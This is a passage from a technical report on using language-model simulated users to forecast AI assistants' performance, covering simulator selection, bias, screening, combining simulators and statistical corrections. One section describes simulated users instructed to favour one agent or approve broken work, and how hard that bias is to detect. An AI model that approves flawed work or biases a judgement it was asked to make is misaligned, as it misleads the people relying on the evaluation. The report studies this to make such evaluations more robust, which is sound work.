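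*Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to compare methods of forecasting how many goods will arrive at a large retailer's warehouses. The simulated population consists of products, each with an automatic rule for reordering stock. One method treats all products as a single total, another forecasts each product separately, and a third summarises groups of similar products. The researchers trained all three on simulated data, then measured their average percentage errors on further simulated data and on real deliveries.

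| Method | Simulated deliveries | Real, normal operation | Real, reduced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of products | 6.3–7.3% | 15.2% | 11.1% |
| Each product separately | 6.6–8.8% | 16.4% | 13.3% |
| Single total | 8.6–10.7% | 22.8% | 18.1% |

The simulation ranked the methods correctly but greatly overstated the accuracy of all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a backtest can help a company choose a method before it has real data.

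The evidence for the full order is weaker than it appears from the table, because another comparison with real deliveries in the same study reverses second and third place. In that comparison, forecasting a single total had errors of 9.4 to 15.3%, and forecasting each product separately had errors of 16.4 to 20.1%. The method that groups products was not included, so it keeps first place, but a random choice among three methods would also pick the winner one time in three.

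## How much does a hindcast check improve the choice when the link is weak?

A tester who scores several simulators on a past trend and keeps the one that fits best hopes it will also be the most accurate after release. How much this selection helps depends on the number of simulators and how strongly past fit correlates with later accuracy.

Give each simulator one score for past fit and one for accuracy after release, both measured in standard deviations from the average simulator. Call the correlation between the two scores ρ. A simulator that is one standard deviation above average on fit will then, on average, be ρ standard deviations above average on accuracy. For the best-fitting of K simulators,

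expected gain = ρ × m(K)

where m(K) is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gain is relative to a simulator picked at random.

| Simulators (K) | m(K) | Gain at ρ = 0.2 | Gain at ρ = 0.5 | Gain at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| 31 | 2.06 | 0.41 | 1.03 | 1.65 |
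| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |

Suppose 31 simulators have calibration errors that average 13 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. These figures are close to those of most simulators in the τ-bench comparison with 451 people. At ρ = 0.8, the best-fitting simulator would have an expected error of about 8 points. At ρ = 0.2, its expected error would be nearly 12 points, and it would be less accurate than the average simulator about a third of the time.

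Adding candidates is a poor substitute for a stronger link. Choosing among ten simulators at ρ = 0.3 gives a larger gain (0.46) than choosing among 31 at ρ = 0.2.

The formula assumes that the fit scores are roughly normal, that accuracy rises linearly with fit, and that the simulators are independent. The last assumption is doubtful. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* compared 24 simulators and found that many behaved almost alike, especially those from the same model family. If 31 simulators are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the gain at ρ = 0.2 falls from 0.41 to 0.31.

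Nobody has measured ρ for hindcasts of user behaviour. The nearest figure comes from τ-bench, where the link between resemblance and calibration error had a strength of 0.15 across all 31 simulators. If past fit predicted calibration error equally well, using it to choose a simulator would lower the expected calibration error by about one point.

### Picking one model or adjusting the average

The earlier climate example shows what a weak link does to the conditioning formula. Suppose everything in it stays the same except the correlation between past trend and future warming, which falls from 0.8 to 0.1:

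- The covariance, which is the correlation times the two spreads, is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.004.
- Dividing by 0.0034, the model variance plus the noise, gives about 1.18.
- The observed trend is 0.06 below the simulated one, so the forecast falls by 0.07°C, from 4.0 to 3.93°C.
- The spread hardly changes, since √(0.64 − 0.005) is still about 0.80°C.

With a correlation of 0.8, the forecast fell to 3.44°C and the spread to 0.58°C. The correction is proportional to the correlation, but the reduction in variance is proportional to its square. A correlation of 0.1 would therefore give one eighth of the correction and one sixty-fourth of the reduction in variance.

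This formula gives the observed past trend little weight when the link is weak. A tester who picks the best-fitting model instead adopts that model's whole forecast, however weak the correlation. The next table gives the typical error (root mean square) of three methods in the same example, assuming that reality behaves like one more draw from the ensemble and that some model matches the observed trend almost exactly.

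| Method | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all models | 0.80°C | 0.80°C |
| Best-fitting model alone | 1.13°C | 0.78°C |
| Conditioning formula | 0.80°C | 0.58°C |

At a correlation of 0.1, the best-fitting model is little better than a random one. Its forecast is worse than the plain average of the models, because its own deviation from that average adds to the uncertainty about reality. With this much noise, picking one model beats the average only when the correlation exceeds about 0.78. The correlations that Tokarska and colleagues found for global temperature, 0.74 and 0.82, are close to that threshold, which may help explain why Reifen and Toumi gained so little by selecting models.

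The selection-gain formula compares the chosen simulator with a random one, so it doesn't show whether averaging the simulators' forecasts would be better than choosing one. When the link is weak, the average is the safer forecast.

### How hard the correlation is to measure

A tester needs to know the correlation to apply the conditioning formula, but can't estimate it precisely from a few simulators. The standard method transforms the measured correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √(K − 3) for K simulators.

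Suppose the correlation r is 0.3 among 12 simulators. Its Fisher transform z is 0.31, with a standard error of 0.33, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.34 to 0.96. This corresponds to a correlation between −0.33 and 0.75. Choosing the simulator with the best hindcast score could therefore bring anything from a loss of 0.5 standard deviations to a gain of 1.2.

Across the six simulators that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared, the correlation between resemblance to individual users and agreement on the ranking of agents is 0.55, with an even wider interval, from −0.47 to 0.94.

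A tester needs 44 independent simulators for the 95% confidence interval around a measured correlation of 0.3 to exclude zero, and 97 for a correlation of 0.2. These numbers are optimistic, because testers usually compare all the simulators with the same group of people using the same assistant. Adding simulators makes the correlation more precise for that group and assistant, but it does not show whether the correlation holds for the next assistant.

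### Why more simulated users do not help

Simulated users are cheap, so a tester might try to make up for a weak link by running many more of them. This removes only one kind of error:

average squared error = bias² + variance ÷ N

where N is the number of simulated users. Suppose 20% of real users correct the assistant, but a simulator's users do so 30% of the time. With 100 simulated users, the typical error is about 11.0 percentage points. With 10,000, it is 10.0. The larger run also gives a 95% interval of about 29 to 31%, which looks very precise and is nowhere near the true value. Jessica Hullman, a researcher at Northwestern University, makes the same comparison in a 2025 blog post: a huge sample does not rescue a survey that reached the wrong people.

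In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this effect by having 11 language models predict real people's views from their profiles. Three tasks used survey questions on party preference, immigration and religion. The fourth used Chinese social-media posts about the collapse in Luckin Coffee's share price. The researchers compared the simulated and real distributions of answers using the total variation distance, where 0 means identical. The table shows the results for a question about which German party people feel closest to.

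| Simulated people | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.380 | 0.318 |
| 50 | 0.191 | 0.326 | 0.163 |
| 100 | 0.174 | 0.330 | 0.181 |
| 250 | 0.161 | 0.313 | 0.151 |

Most of the improvement came within the first 50 to 100 people. With samples of real answers instead, the distance kept falling towards zero.

Better information about each person reduced the bias more. With no profile, GPT-4.1 had a distance of 0.67 on the party question. Twenty details about each person lowered it to 0.30, and 100 details to 0.16. But going from 60 to 80 details made the match slightly worse. In about a quarter of such steps across the models and tasks, the predictions for individuals improved while the match to the population worsened, or the reverse.

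These were single answers to fixed questions, so 50 to 100 may be too few for long conversations with many possible outcomes. A hindcast also needs enough simulated users to limit the noise in its scores. If 36% of the variation in the scores is noise, a true ρ of 0.5 falls to 0.4. Adding users can bring it back up to 0.5 at most.

### Screening out clear failures

Some faults are enough to disqualify a simulator without calculating a correlation. In one of the tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a simulated user asked two agents for a complete YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent made the image files, while the other only wrote prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". A test with this user could not distinguish between the two agents on that task, however well the simulator had reproduced a past trend.

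A tester can look for such faults by reading a few dozen conversations per simulator, then drop the simulators that have them and treat the rest as equals. A simulator should be dropped only for faults that directly affect the test result. Dropping the fifth of simulators with the worst past fit would gain very little when the link is weak. At ρ = 0.2, the remaining simulators would on average be only 0.07 standard deviations more accurate than the full set.

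A hindcast is more useful for screening if it includes quantities that did not change. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models with people in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A simulator that produces such false effects could do well on a trend that rose and then forecast a large response to a release that users barely notice.

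Automatic screening works best when a fault is widespread. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues instructed some simulated users to favour a particular agent, then tested whether the researchers' ranking score could distinguish the biased populations from sound ones. The AUC was 0.99 when the bias affected all the conversations they had targeted, but 0.55 when it affected a tenth of them.

Screening single conversations was even harder. A threshold strict enough to let through only 5% of the damaged conversations also removed 90% of the undamaged simulated ones. One older scoring method gave users who had been told to approve broken work a higher score than the undamaged users in about 99% of comparisons.

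### Combining simulators

If one simulator leaves out behaviour that another includes, a mixture of the two may resemble the public better than either does alone. The comparison of 24 simulators tested this with real WildChat conversations, 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing. The method had four steps:

1. Have each simulator pursue the goals of the real users in new conversations.
2. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how the user makes requests, gives background, responds and writes.
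3. Convert the descriptions into numerical vectors and sort them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. Compare the share of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

The researchers summarised the differences with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each population with the average of the two and is 0 when the shares are identical. To combine two simulators, they picked one at random for each conversation.

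| Simulated population | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| gemma-4-31B-it and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

The best pair for coding closed only about 9% of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and real users. Of the 11 pairs tested, six outperformed the better of their two members on coding, and seven did so on writing. A tester therefore needs real conversations to find out which pairs help, and should confirm the choice on conversations not used to make it.

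Mixing simulators cannot supply behaviour that all of them lack. On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to reproduce the terse messages and blunt orders of real users, and produced too many thanks and too much enthusiasm. Other general-purpose models probably have some of the same flaws. The study measured only how closely simulated users resembled real ones, so it does not show whether the mixtures predict an assistant's success rate any better.

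*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much error simulators share. It compared six language models' answers to 60 opinion questions, given as people from 12 countries, with real surveys. Errors shared by all six models made up 58% of the error variance. Averaging the models removes the other 42%, which lowers the typical error by only about a quarter.

Because simulators can share errors, agreement between them is also a weak sign of accuracy. Zerhoudi took the 20% of two-country comparisons with the most disagreement and sent them to be checked against people's answers. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8% were off by more than ten percentage points, compared with 63.7% before this step. Measuring disagreement helps a tester decide what to check first, but it does not make the unchecked results safe to use.

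### Correcting the results with a small human sample

Real people can reveal a bias that all simulators share. Hullman and colleagues describe *prediction-powered inference*, a method that starts from a human result and uses the simulation to make it more precise:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average on the same cases − simulated average on many cases)

The weight λ depends on how well the simulation predicts individual human results. Suppose an assistant fails on 12% of tasks with 200 real people. With simulated users, it fails on 8% of those same tasks and on 9% of a larger set of 10,000. The tasks in the human sample were slightly easier than those in the larger set, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 12 − (8 − 9) = 13%. The simulator's general tendency to understate failures cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated results.

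The gain in precision depends on r, which here is the correlation between real and simulated results on the same cases. With a very large simulated sample and the best λ,

equivalent number of people = n ÷ (1 − r²)

where n is the number of real people. At r = 0.3, 200 people are worth about 220. At r = 0.8, they are worth about 556. If r is zero, the simulation adds nothing, but in large samples it does no harm either.

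The gains reported so far are small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated answers to 10,000 human answers about moral dilemmas gave at most the precision of 11,275 human answers, which corresponds to a correlation (r) of roughly 0.35 between simulated and human answers. In another, the gain was up to 14%.

The main cost is recruiting people. The method also requires that the human cases come from the same population as the simulated ones, and that nobody used the human results to train the simulator. If the participants are paid volunteers, the correction makes the estimate right for that group, but bias can differ a good deal between groups, as it did in *Lost in Simulation*. The method also doesn't work for rare faults, since 200 people will almost never see a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher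 with enough human data to estimate the bias reliably would be just as happy using that data alone.

A cheaper option is to measure the bias where human results already exist and subtract it elsewhere. Zerhoudi estimated the bias for each survey question in seven countries and subtracted it in the other five, which lowered the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. A tester could measure a simulator's bias with the current assistant and subtract it from the forecast for the next one. This works only if the bias is about the same for both assistants. There is some reason to doubt that, because correcting the OpenAI forecasts with past errors would have made them worse overall.

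### Using the simulation as advice in a live test

In an *A/B test*, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The company can use simulated users to predict which version will win, while still letting the results from real users decide. Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues at Amazon worked out how to do this in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026).

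An ordinary test has a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, 2.5% in each direction. If the simulation favours the new assistant, the tester can allow a 3.75% risk of wrongly finding it better and a 1.25% risk of wrongly finding it worse. The total risk stays at 5%, but a real difference in the expected direction becomes easier to detect.

Suppose an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The shifted test raises that chance to about 85% if the advice is right and lowers it to about 71% if the advice is wrong, so the advice must be right about 65% of the time to be worth using. The SimulatorArena method, which put 30 of 36 pairs of agents (83%) in the right order, would exceed this threshold. OpenAI's replay forecasts from WildChat, at 63.9%, would fall just below it.

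Benomar and colleagues tried the method on stored ratings of films, jokes, music and books, not in a live test. Language models predicted each person's new ratings from their past ones. Advice about direction helped with the films but could hurt with the jokes, where the predictions were noisier. The researchers also used predictions for individual people, in a more flexible version of the correction formula, and needed up to 30% fewer participants.

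The tester has to set the direction and size of the shift before seeing any results, or the 5% guarantee no longer holds. A live test also exposes real people to the new assistant. It suits questions such as which version completes more tasks, but it can't find a serious safety problem before anyone uses the system.

### Keeping a later release for a blind check

The tester can also freeze the simulators and save a later release for a blind check, which takes little extra effort apart from the wait. The tester should compare each forecast with the persistence baseline. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's simulation only tied with that baseline.

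One release provides only weak evidence. A simulator has to beat persistence on at least 15 of 20 independent faults before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's simulation did so on 11. Real faults are also not fully independent, since a single change to the assistant can affect several of them.

The tester should freeze all the candidates, including those with a poor hindcast. Following only the winner would show how accurate that simulator is, but not whether past fit was a good reason to choose it. With all 12 simulators from the earlier example, every release gives a new estimate of the correlation ρ. An estimate of 0.3 from one release would have a 95% interval of −0.33 to 0.75. If the estimates averaged 0.3 over five releases, the interval would narrow to 0.02 to 0.54.

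That calculation treats the releases as independent, but the same 12 simulators appear in each, so the true interval is wider. Five releases might also take a year or more, and by then the tester will probably want newer simulators that the check didn't cover.
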